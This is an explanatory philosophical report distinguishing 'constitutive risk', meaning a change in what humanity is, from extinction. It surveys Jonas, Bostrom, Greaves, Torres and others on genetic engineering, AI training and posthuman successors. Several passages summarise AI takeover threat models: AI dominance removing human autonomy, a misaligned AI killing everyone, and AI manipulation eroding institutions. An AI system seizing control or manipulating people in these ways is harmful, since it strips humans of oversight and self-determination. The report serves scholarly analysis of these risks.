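# Constitutive risk: changing what humanity is, as distinct from ending it

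## What is a constitutive risk?

A constitutive risk is the risk that those who come after us will lack, or hold in altered form, something that makes humanity what it is, whether or not humans die out. It differs from the more familiar risk of extinction, such as a pandemic that kills everybody, because it could happen without anyone dying early. People could go on having healthy children, but after some generations of genetic choice, or of handing the world over to minds that people built, the inhabitants might care about nothing that a person alive today would recognise as human. They might be perfectly content, yet form no friendships, feel no grief for their dead, and find the idea of owing somebody an apology meaningless.

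Extinction is the standard example of an existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition covers more than extinction, since the survivors of a collapse could also lose their potential permanently. Nick Bostrom and others have sorted such risks into several classes. It is less clear whether the definition covers the contented strangers. Ord counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity", so if the strangers could still tell right from wrong, humanity's potential might be intact.

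A successor is whoever inherits the human world, whether ordinary descendants, genetically altered ones, uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers) or AI systems. A posthuman is a successor so altered that one may doubt whether to call it human. Although "risk" suggests a bad outcome, the definition of constitutive risk leaves open whether the change would be a loss, and some people would welcome it.

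This report uses "constitutive risk", which is not an established term, as a label for an older distinction between changing what humanity is and ending it. One of the clearest versions comes from the German-born Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993).

### Jonas's rule

Jonas's main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. It considers threats ranging from nuclear war and ecological ruin to genetic engineering. Jonas applied the same rule to all of them, that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes and discusses this prohibition. Extinction would end humanity's existence, whereas the contented strangers are a case where humanity still exists, in some sense, but has lost its essence.

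Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture he gave seven years before the book, that a new rule was needed because all earlier ethics had rested on assumptions that no longer hold. Moralists assumed that the human condition was fixed, that one could readily work out from it what was good for people, and that actions affected only neighbours and contemporaries. "Love thy neighbour as thyself", for example, is a rule for people who are alive at the same time. Jonas illustrated this outlook with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at how humans sail the winter sea and plough the earth year after year. Despite their cleverness, the earth stays unwearied and the sea stays full of fish. Only the city, the small human enclave, was fragile enough to need looking after, so ethics concerned itself with the city.

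Jonas argued that the effects of modern technology now spread over the whole planet and far into the future, and that many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation that earlier actions have already altered, and experience becomes a poor guide. Meanwhile, our power to act grows faster than our ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to know as much as possible and a duty to admit how little we can know.

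Jonas thought the most ominous change was that people had begun to use technology on human beings themselves. He gave three examples: slowing or stopping ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and "the genetic control of future men". Ageing is the most useful example here because no one intends harm and hardly anyone is harmed. Jonas reasoned that a world that abolished death would also have to abolish birth to avoid filling up. The same people would go on living together, with no newcomers to see things for the first time. Everyone would have what people have always wished for, but the species might still be worse off. On genetics he mostly asked questions. Who would design the new human beings, by what standards and with what knowledge? Does anyone have a right to experiment on people who do not yet exist?

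Jonas thought the older principles could not answer this question, and he took Kant's as his test case. Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. This is a test of consistency, and one can consistently imagine humanity ending, or people today gaining happiness by making later generations miserable. A duty to keep humanity going therefore needs another basis. Jonas proposed a different imperative, addressed more to public policy than to private conduct: act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

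Jonas included the word "genuine" because he cared about what humanity is as well as whether it survives. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) traces his reasoning in *The Heuristics of Fear*. Human beings are, as far as Jonas could tell, the only creatures that can take responsibility, and he held that their first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible. If a population survived without that capacity, the reason for wanting it to survive would be gone. The obligation therefore covers both "the that and the what" of human existence. For this reason, Jonas was less concerned with the right of future people to be happy, since he thought happiness too vague a measure, than with their duty to be truly human and the danger that our technology might leave them unable to have such a duty.

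One objection is that if our successors have no complaint, we have no standing to complain for them. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books raises this objection and finds Jonas's reply in his book: "The absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." We may have shaped our successors' wishes ourselves, so their satisfaction cannot clear us of blame.

This is probably Jonas's best argument for treating essence separately. When a process shapes the preferences of the people it produces, their approval is weak evidence that the process was good. But the argument proves less than he wanted, because every upbringing shapes wishes, and a woman whose parents taught her to love music is not mistaken in loving it. Jonas needed a standard independent of both generations to tell good shaping from bad, and he tried to find it in nature. He argued that living things strive to go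 on living and have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that beings with purposes therefore ought to exist, above all human beings, who can take responsibility for the rest.

Few readers will accept all of those steps. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, finds something naive and even troubling in such a direct appeal to nature. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, judges the proof untenable but thinks the duty can be justified without it, because nobody can hold a moral principle to be supreme without caring whether anyone will be around to follow it. His argument is about existence, but it seems to apply fairly well to essence too, since successors who could not understand a moral principle could not follow it either. However, it gives no reason to preserve the parts of human life that morality does not need, such as humour or a taste for music.

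Jonas also gave predictions of disaster priority over predictions of great benefits, even when the two are equally well founded. Dinneen reports that his reasons were the size of the stakes and the poor quality of our predictions. A society that wrongly turns down a benefit can usually change its mind later, but one that has wrongly gambled away its own nature cannot get it back, and might not want to.

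Jonas also thought fear could teach us what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want", he wrote, and he recommended imagining distortions of humanity and noticing what makes us recoil. He called this the heuristics of fear. This fear takes effort, because people feel the fate of remote descendants less strongly than the prospect of their own death. Readers who disliked the contented strangers have already tried the method. Its weakness is that people also recoil from what is merely unfamiliar, and they cannot tell from the feeling alone whether something they value is at stake.

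### Is the rule too cautious to use?

The standard objection is that a rule like this forbids everything. Rendall (2017), who ultimately defends Jonas, illustrates the problem in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* with an example from the philosopher Neil Manson. High greenhouse gas emissions might bring about catastrophe, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, which might bring militarist governments to power, which might start a nuclear war. If the bare possibility of disaster is enough for a veto, the rule forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them, and so gives no guidance. Applying the rule to humanity's essence makes this worse, as Rendall notes, because on a loose reading almost any large innovation could put that essence at stake. Compulsory schooling and the contraceptive pill might both count. Huning (1999), in *Assessments under Risk*, doubts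 more generally that absolute principles can guide decisions about technology.

Jonas did not mean to stop all action. Franzini Tibaldeo points out that Jonas called hope a condition of acting and wanted fear to give people the courage to take responsibility. This settles what Jonas intended, but not the objection, which was about what his rule implies.

Rendall's own defence does better. The loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still count, and far-fetched stories drop out. (Jonas himself asked for well-grounded possibilities, as opposed to fearful fantasies.) What remains is a case for insurance, which Rendall makes with some arithmetic. Suppose a homeowner thinks it 60% likely that the yearly chance of the house burning down is 1 in 10,000, and 40% likely that it is 1 in 1,000. A fire would cost $500,000 and the policy costs $200 a year. Going by the likelier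 estimate alone, the expected loss is $50 and the policy is a waste of money. Weighing both estimates gives

(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230,

and the homeowner should insure. The more alarming estimate drives the decision although it is probably wrong. Since nobody can do such a sum for every new technology, Rendall would treat Jonas's imperative as a standing rule that takes the worst gambles off the table, and would confine it to a short list of dangers whose mechanism we understand. Climate change and nuclear war are on the list.

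Neither of those is a threat to humanity's essence in particular, and Rendall's defence succeeds only for the half of the rule that concerns existence. The insurance calculation needs a value for what might be lost. Most people would agree that extinction would be an immense loss, but they disagree about how much would be lost through constitutive change.

The more promising reply to the other half is to read "essence" narrowly. Chernilo stresses that Jonas wanted to keep open the range of things human beings might still become, not to preserve one particular image of man. Strachan Donnelley, in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, takes the essence to be the capacity for moral responsibility. On either reading, the rule permits most technology. It would allow repairing a gene that would kill a child by the age of five, since the repair neither limits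 what humans might become nor damages anyone's capacity for moral responsibility. It would forbid a drug that made a whole population docile.

The narrow reading also has a drawback, because scrupulously responsible successors would pass Donnelley's version of the test however alien they were in other ways. Anyone who still feels that such a world has lost something needs a richer account of what counts as human, which would make the rule forbid more again. There may be no version of the rule that both protects everything people care about and leaves them free to act. The rule can at least shift the burden of proof onto those who want to make changes that later generations could not undo.

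### How people might change their successors

When Jonas gave his lecture in 1972, nobody had yet been born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body. He could only sketch the means of changing humanity. They have since become more definite, and four terms cover most of them.

*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell alters the sequence when it repairs the cut. Doctors can also edit other cells, such as the blood cells of a sick adult, but the patient's children don't inherit those changes.

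In *embryo selection*, parents choose which of their IVF embryos to implant after a clinic reads the DNA of a few cells taken from each. They may want to avoid a disease caused by a single gene, or they may use a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Selection doesn't alter DNA, so it can only pick among the combinations of variants that the two parents happen to produce, while editing can introduce a variant that neither of them carries.

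*AI training* is the process by which an AI system acquires its abilities and tendencies, which programmers do not write in line by line. For a language model, training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, first until the model predicts human-written text well, and then until it gives the kind of answer that its developers, or other models acting for them, rate highly. Both stages shape what the finished system favours and refuses, and the developers have to find out afterwards, largely by testing, how close it is to what they wanted.

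*Value drift* is change in what agents care about, over time or across generations, without anyone having chosen the end point. Christian moralists once condemned lending money at interest as a sin, and it is now an ordinary business. Many people pushed for individual steps, but nobody planned the overall change. Drift can also happen within a line of AI systems, such as when developers train each new model partly on text that earlier models wrote. The opposite condition is value lock-in, in which one set of values is fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct it.

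Editing, selection and training are deliberate, while drift is not. But deliberate acts also have unintended effects, and a constitutive risk can lie in either the intended or the unintended ones. Parents who choose embryos with a high score for some trait intend to have a certain kind of child. They do not intend the other effects of the same genetic variants, or what happens to a population when millions of couples make similar choices. Similarly, a company that trains an AI system to be agreeable intends to make a pleasant product, but its users may slowly become unused to being contradicted without anyone intending it.

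Jonas had both kinds in mind. He described modern technology as having a "utopian" drift, meaning that it carries people towards total changes in their condition whether or not they planned them. His account of behaviour control shows how planned steps can lead to an unplanned outcome. Doctors begin by relieving patients of distressing symptoms, which hardly anyone would oppose. The next step is a short one, to controlling difficult people for society's benefit, and then perhaps to giving schoolchildren drugs that make them want to learn. He saw another change under way that didn't involve medicine. Technical success rewards the inventive side of human nature at the expense of its other sides, so that as people's power expands they undergo "a contraction of [their] self-conception and being".

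Whether a change is deliberate affects what anyone can do about it. A deliberate change is the work of a person or firm that can give reasons for it and that a law can stop. Parliament can forbid clinics to edit embryos, but it would struggle to draft a ban on the gradual narrowing that Jonas described, because no one in particular is carrying it out.

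## Does existential risk already include it?

Existential risk partly includes constitutive risk. The best-known definitions of existential risk cover a changed humanity when the change destroys most of what could have been good about the future, but not when the successors do well. Other definitions differ, and a few treat a change that some people hope for as a catastrophe.

### Bostrom's two lists

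In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided them into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, for instance after an asteroid strike. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. In a *shriek*, posthumans arrive but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance if one uploaded mind makes itself superintelligent and runs the world to suit itself. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost entirely disappeared.

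So existential risk has always included more than extinction. But the arrival of posthumans isn't itself the disaster in any of the four classes. Crunches are disasters because posthumans never arrive, and shrieks and whimpers are disasters because of what posthumans later do or become.

Bostrom and Jonas would both call the world of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* a catastrophe, but for different reasons. In the novel, the state grows embryos in bottles, conditions children to like the caste it has chosen for them, and keeps adults happy with a drug. Jonas would have objected that such people can no longer take responsibility for anything. Bostrom mentions the novel in describing one of his crunches, because a stable world government of this type could keep humanity below the posthuman level for ever. A government that left people as free and responsible as they are now and blocked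 only the route to posthumanity would still be a crunch, but Jonas would have had much less to say against it.

Of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, the whimper comes closest to constitutive risk. He thought that one kind of whimper, in which evolution erodes our core values, should weigh heavily in long-term planning. But the category covers only part of constitutive risk. A whimper requires a posthuman civilisation to arise first, so it excludes cases where ordinary humans' values wither.

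The 2002 paper's measure of harm also has a gap. Bostrom counts a global disaster as existential if it is "terminal", meaning it either kills its victims or does them permanent damage that leaves them far less able to lead the lives they hope for. If someone has lowered people's hopes to fit their circumstances, those people have lost nothing by this test. Jonas had the same worry about successors who have no complaint.

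*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four classes with four others based on technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. *Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. *Permanent stagnation* means that it survives but never reaches maturity. *Flawed realisation* means that it reaches maturity in a way that irreparably wastes most of the possible value. *Subsequent ruination* means that it reaches maturity and starts well, but things later go irreparably wrong.

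Some of his examples of flawed realisation are constitutive changes. In one, machines replace people and run a rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys it. In another, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but some other crucial ingredient of a good future is missing. The contented strangers from the start of the previous section fit the second example if friendship, grief and apology made up most of the value. If these made up only a tenth of it, the strangers would not be a catastrophe on this account, however alien they were.

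By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes any beings from this planet who can develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. He defines it this broadly because he sees nothing to suggest that what we have reason to value is limited to our biological species. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, he thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

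### Counting the value lost

The examples of flawed realisation rest on a judgement about how much value has been lost. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) defines the term by that judgement. She starts with a simpler definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, our species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Second, if genetically enhanced posthumans or AI systems took our place, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they shared the two properties that she thinks make humans special, intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity to feel). She allows that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe, if those machines went on to create large numbers of other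 beings with good lives.

The definition she leans towards is that an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is an average over all the ways things might go, with more weight on the likelier ones. Immediate, painless extinction serves as the yardstick. In slightly simplified symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

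E(V) − E(V, given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V, given extinction)],

where V is value and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would be reasonable too.

In a made-up example, the expected value of the future is 100 and its value after extinction is 0. Somebody who thinks happiness is nearly all that matters might put the contented strangers' future at 95, a loss of 5, which is not a catastrophe. Somebody who thinks friendship, grief and responsibility account for most of the value might put it at 30. That loss of 70 is a catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if it is 90%. Both people accept the definition, and they may agree about every fact of the strangers' lives.

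Another difficulty is who does the valuing. Greaves holds the value function V fixed, though she lets the probabilities vary with the evaluator and the time, since people have different evidence. A fixed V is harmless for an asteroid, but a constitutive change alters the evaluators. The strangers, using their own V, might score their world at 100 and ours at 40. Anyone who calls their arrival a catastrophe has to hold either that V is objective or that our V takes precedence over theirs, and the definition leaves that open.

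Greaves thinks that Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is equivalent to hers if "potential" is read sensibly. On that reading, losing potential means that probability has moved from good futures to bad ones, even if the best future is still possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. If "potential" meant only the best future still possible, the dictatorship would have destroyed none, which seems wrong. The same reasoning applies to people bred for obedience. Some later generation might conceivably edit itself back, but a slim chance of reversal shouldn't stop the change from counting as a loss of potential.

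### Counting who survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start from survival instead of value. They ask whether humanity will survive AI over the next few thousand years and distinguish four bad outcomes. In extinction, no human life remains. In near-extinction, the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In loss of control, AI systems govern but may leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count the first three as existential but not the last, though they say readers may substitute their own terms.

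Loss of autonomy includes some constitutive change, because people who cannot make meaningful choices have lost something central to human life even if they are well fed. But it covers only that loss, and only when AI is the cause. Several centuries of loss of control might change people a good deal and still not count as existential. If "human life" means our species, then humanity does not survive being replaced, however well the replacements live, which is the opposite of Greaves's result.

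The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the word "extinction" is itself to blame for much of the confusion. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six senses of the phrase and concentrates on three:

- Terminal extinction: our species, *Homo sapiens*, disappears entirely and for ever.
- Final extinction: our species disappears for ever and leaves no successor.
- Normative extinction: we have successors, but they lack something that they ought to have.

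If genetic engineers produced ageless posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of our species then died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If a badly designed AI killed everyone and then made paperclips forever, that would be normative extinction, because the AI would lack whatever one thinks gives a future its value. It would not be final extinction either, because the AI would be a successor.

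Normative extinction is the nearest existing term to constitutive risk, but it is a failure by definition, whereas a constitutive change may be good or bad. The phrase "something that they ought to have" also leaves each person to decide what that something is. A utilitarian might say consciousness and Jonas would have said responsibility, so they would disagree about which futures count as normative extinction.

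Torres uses these distinctions to accuse many of the prominent people who warn about extinction from AI of not much minding terminal extinction, so long as the right successors followed. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, goes further and classes the goal of creating a posthuman species as a form of "pro-extinctionism", arguing that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. Most of the argument depends on that "probably", which Torres does little to support. The earlier article allowed that posthumans might keep some of us around, if only as pets. But Torres is right that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to replace it.

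### Four cases

The table sorts four cases by Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk (rows) and by whether something that makes humanity what it is has gone or changed (columns).

| | Constitutive | Not constitutive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential | A population engineered into contented obedience | An asteroid strike that kills everyone; permanent stagnation of unchanged humans |
| Not existential | Gradual replacement by a flourishing new species | None of the four (a global recession would go here) |

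The asteroid is easy to classify because it ends humanity early and leaves nobody who could have changed. Greaves notes that some people doubt early extinction would be so bad, for example because of what humans do to other species. They can still accept that it is an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom counts every premature extinction as one and says the definition does not require it to be bad on balance.

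Permanent stagnation is more contentious. If people much like us lived on Earth for the next billion years, never settling space or altering their own nature, no constitutive change would have occurred. Yet Bostrom considers the loss comparable to extinction because so many possible lives would never be lived. A billion people on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, comes to about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. His lower estimate for biological humans spread through the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives of a century each. The Earth-bound future would therefore contain about one ten-quadrillionth of the possible lives.

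That sum assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life that does not yet exist counts as much as one that does. Bostrom calls these simplifying assumptions, but many people would reject them. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that many would find it odd to equate a billion years of sustainable and equitable life with extinction in a nuclear war. For anyone who shares their doubt, stagnation belongs one row down, beside the recession.

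In the third case, a government edits embryos so that everybody enjoys following orders. The change is constitutive because people lose the capacity to judge for themselves. It is also existential, because hardly anyone would still want to undo it and most of what humanity might have become is out of reach. Bostrom could classify it as permanent stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how far the population's technology advanced.

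The most likely objector is someone who thinks contentment is what makes a life good. In her example of a catastrophic dictatorship, Greaves stipulates that most future people live in very poor conditions, whereas the people considered here are happy. If they also multiplied and spread across the galaxy, their total happiness might be enormous. Greaves does allow that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count as a catastrophe, but the objector would first have to believe in such a value.

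In the last case, a new species slowly and peacefully replaces ours, and its members live well in ways we would only half understand. Neither Bostrom nor Greaves would call this a catastrophe, but Torres would call it terminal extinction. The table doesn't settle the separate question of whether it would be a loss. One could also dispute whether the change is constitutive. If the new species kept everything that matters about being human and differed only in its chromosomes, the change was biological, not constitutive, and the case belongs with the recession too.

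### When preventing one means causing the other

On Bostrom's account, the same policies sometimes can't guard against both constitutive and existential risk, because permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Ord, in a passage that Torres quotes, likewise thinks that preserving humanity for ever as it is now could squander most of its potential. A treaty against heritable genome editing and uploading, enforced so well that no later generation could repeal it, would remove the constitutive risk from those two sources. But it would also prevent humanity from gaining abilities that Bostrom lists among those of a mature civilisation, and so might amount to permanent stagnation.

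Greaves uses Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite of a catastrophe, an event that raises the expected value of the future by at least roughly as much as the future was already worth. She lists human enhancement among the things that might qualify. The same constitutive change could therefore be worth almost any sacrifice to prevent, or something to hope for, depending on how one values the result.

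The conflict is narrower than it first looks, because Bostrom objects to permanent closure, and a law that a later parliament can repeal is not permanent. He also gives a reason for caution that Jonas might have endorsed. If a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, he says, we could all agree on one and still choose badly, because the future that looked best at that moment might be dismally flawed. Since we may be confused about what is valuable, he wants us to protect our ability to recognise value, and to gain knowledge and power without corrupting our values. A change that made people docile would fail that condition, but one that removed only their capacity for grief and left their judgement intact might well meet it.

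### Slow is not the same as constitutive

Speed does not separate constitutive risk from existential risk, because an existential catastrophe could also develop slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one, although she draws the distinction for another purpose. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that leaves no room for people. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms build up. AI systems spread disinformation, manipulate people, put them out of work and help governments watch them, and each of these weakens the institutions that a society depends on. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, until civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

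The accumulative path is gradual but ends in collapse, a familiar kind of existential catastrophe whose survivors could be exactly like us. Constitutive change can be quick. Torres's engineered posthumans needed only a generation or two, and a government with the means and the will could alter every child born in a single year.

Confusing accumulative risk with constitutive risk would lead to the wrong precautions. If Kasirzadeh is right about the accumulative path, stronger institutions make it less likely. But they may do nothing to prevent constitutive change, which a stable, efficient society could carry out more thoroughly than a failing one. The same technology can also contribute to both risks. AI systems that manipulate people might destroy the trust that elections and markets depend on, or they might leave elections and markets working but change what voters and customers want.

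### Whose values?

Nearly every dispute over the table depended on what somebody values. Cremer and Kemp regard this as a defect in the definitions. The dominant approach in the field, which they call techno-utopian, combines three beliefs: that posthuman lives could be far better than ours, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents from the World Transhumanist Association were men. The second figure is weak evidence, because it shows who joined an association, not who would accept its ideas, and they admit that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. Still, a definition that counts humans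 staying as they are as a catastrophe clearly favours some people's values over others'.

Cremer and Kemp think more abstract definitions have the same problem. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to a potential without already having some idea what it is. They concede it is reasonable to reply that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options at once. But there is little agreement about outcomes other than extinction, and the two constitutive cases in the table are among the disputed ones. Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes and likelihood of catastrophes as a science, and treating the badness of extinction and the merits of different societies as separate ethical questions.

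Bostrom had already conceded much of the premise in 2013, when he wrote that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are partly evaluative and that he expected people to disagree about transformations of human nature in particular. He didn't think this spoiled the concept, since "democracy" is partly evaluative too, and a jar of pebbles is still clearly not a democracy. Greaves was responding to a suggestion from Cotton-Barratt and Ord that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, but her answer also bears on Cremer and Kemp. She argues that people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad. Without value in the definition, people may agree about which events qualify, but they will disagree about how bad those events are, and she doubts that this makes for a better discussion.

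Cremer and Kemp's proposed separation of science from ethics seems right for extinction. A geologist can estimate the chance of an enormous volcanic eruption without a view on whether future people matter. The separation helps less with constitutive change. Cremer and Kemp would like the science to concern *Homo sapiens*, a species that researchers can observe and consult, but a population engineered into obedience might still belong to that species. The case would then fall to ethics, where they suggest beginning with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and contented obedience would be a good candidate.

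The term "constitutive risk" leaves open whether the change is for the worse, but it isn't wholly neutral. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that whether and how we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, and that this depends in turn on what we value about humans. What counts as "something that makes humanity what it is" also depends on what we value. People who prize reason above everything else will watch for its loss, but they may not count it as a constitutive change if their descendants stop laughing.

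## When would our successors stop being human in the sense that matters?

"Human" can mean a biological species or whatever people value about being human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, many superficial disagreements about enhancement come from switching between these two meanings. Anyone who fears a constitutive change has to say what must continue for our successors to count as human. It might be membership in the species, a set of capacities, continuity with our minds or culture, or some mixture of these.

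### Belonging to the species

Biologists have no list of features that an organism must have to belong to *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Tim Lewens explains why in New Humanist (2016). Darwin spent eight years studying barnacles and concluded that it was "hopeless" to look for any part or organ that never varied. People vary too, even in how they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines differ only in the arrowheads at their ends. Most Western readers see the lines as unequal, but San foragers in the Kalahari did not. Most biologists therefore treat a species as a twig on the tree of life. An organism belongs to it by descent, much as people belong to the Royal Family because of who their parents are.

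If descent is what counts, then no change of traits, however drastic, takes anyone out of the species by itself. A population engineered into obedience would still have human ancestors. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses three thought experiments to show how little the survival of the species guarantees:

- Last Man Standing: a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can stay alive and have children but can never rebuild the population.
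- The Stupid Virus: an infection removes everybody's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- Hell on Earth: everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

*Homo sapiens* survives in all three scenarios, but Finneron-Burns doubts that this would reassure people who worry about extinction. But only the Stupid Virus is clearly a constitutive change. The last couple might be as witty and conscientious as anyone alive today, and the wretched might be exactly like us, which is partly why their situation is so terrible.

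The species account can also be too strict. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that environmental damage gives all our descendants inheritable traits that biologists would rightly take as signs of a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. Writers such as Bostrom and Greaves would not regard a new species as a catastrophe in itself. To accommodate them, Sauchelli defines a property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism "properly related" to it. The relation could be partly cultural, requiring successors to be able to appreciate and develop what we made. H includes the new species and excludes machines, but it is hard to explain "properly related" for long without referring to capacities or culture.

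### Having the right capacities

The Stupid Virus is disturbing because of what its victims can no longer do. Perhaps, then, being human means having certain capacities, such as reason, language, a response to moral arguments and the ability to make and enjoy art. Justifying such a list is harder than writing it.

Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, looks for a method that depends less on recoil than Jonas's did, since not long ago many people recoiled from interracial marriage. He turns to the capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed with the economist Amartya Sen. It judges a society by how far it lets its members exercise basic human capabilities such as thought and affiliation with others. Nussbaum bases her list of capabilities on what people in many cultures and periods have valued. Goldin argues that societies condemn one another's ways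 of exercising a capability but agree that people should be able to exercise it somehow.

Goldin then applies the method to several cases. He would prevent any technology that took large steps towards merging people into a hive mind, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, because such a merger would end their ability to choose what they experience and produce. He would welcome a drug that helped a patient reach emotional balance, but not one that made her immune to every unpleasant emotion. He sees no plausible objection to prosthetic limbs. He is less sure about genetically engineered super-athletes, who might destroy sport and so damage the capability for play. He is also less sure about indefinite life extension, which he distrusts but Nussbaum accepts. The method gives firm answers mostly where people already agree, so it may organise their intuitions more than it corrects them.

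Goldin also discusses a test from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who objects to any enhancement that would make people reject how they previously valued their experiences and activities. Agar's example is the pod people in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. They can do many things we can't, but their values are so alien that we couldn't want to become them. Goldin replies that religious conversion and growing up can also overturn what a person values. A child who plods through piano scales may end up with musical tastes she wouldn't have welcomed in advance.

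A capacities account also has the awkward consequence that humanity could continue without any humans, in uploads or conscious AI systems that could reason, make discoveries and enjoy their lives. As Finneron-Burns reports, the philosopher Derek Shiller concludes that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

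The political scientist Francis Fukuyama tried to avoid such results by refusing to single out any one capacity. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he used the name "Factor X" for the essence that remains after setting aside race, gender, talent, wealth and everything else that differs between people. He thought the modern demand for equal dignity presupposes such an essence. Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* quotes him as writing that it "cannot be reduced to the possession of moral choice, or reason, or language". He thought it was all of these combined with sociability, sentience, emotions and consciousness in a human whole, which every member of the species has the genetic endowment to become. Fukuyama considered the full range of human emotions at least as important as reason, because people's aims and values come from what they want and fear.

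Goldin complains that Fukuyama never discusses how we are to know what Factor X contains. Fukuyama's own examples raise a further problem, because each has some of the qualities that make up Factor X and lacks the rest. In the interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he says that Neanderthals' pain and grief would deserve protection, but that there would be a strong case against giving them full rights if their minds never developed past the age of seven. He compares his dog's emotions to those of a three- or four-year-old child. He doubts that a chatbot feels anything when it says "please". If these qualities can occur separately, it is hard to see why Factor X should be all or nothing, as it would have to be to support equal rights.

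### Continuing our minds or our culture

Intelligent aliens might have every capacity on Nussbaum's list, but few people would say humanity lived on in them. A successor seems to need some connection with us. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines successive generations that don't know earlier ones existed, each starting from scratch. These people would belong to our species and could be as clever as we are, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

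Sauchelli approaches continuity by asking what sort of thing each of us is. Animalists hold that we are human organisms, while supporters of psychological theories hold that we are minds or selves. The organism and the mind usually exist together, but machines could keep a body alive after it had permanently lost all memory and experience, leaving the organism without the mind. Many people think that if a surgeon moved their brain into another body, they would go with the brain, which suggests that they think of themselves as minds.

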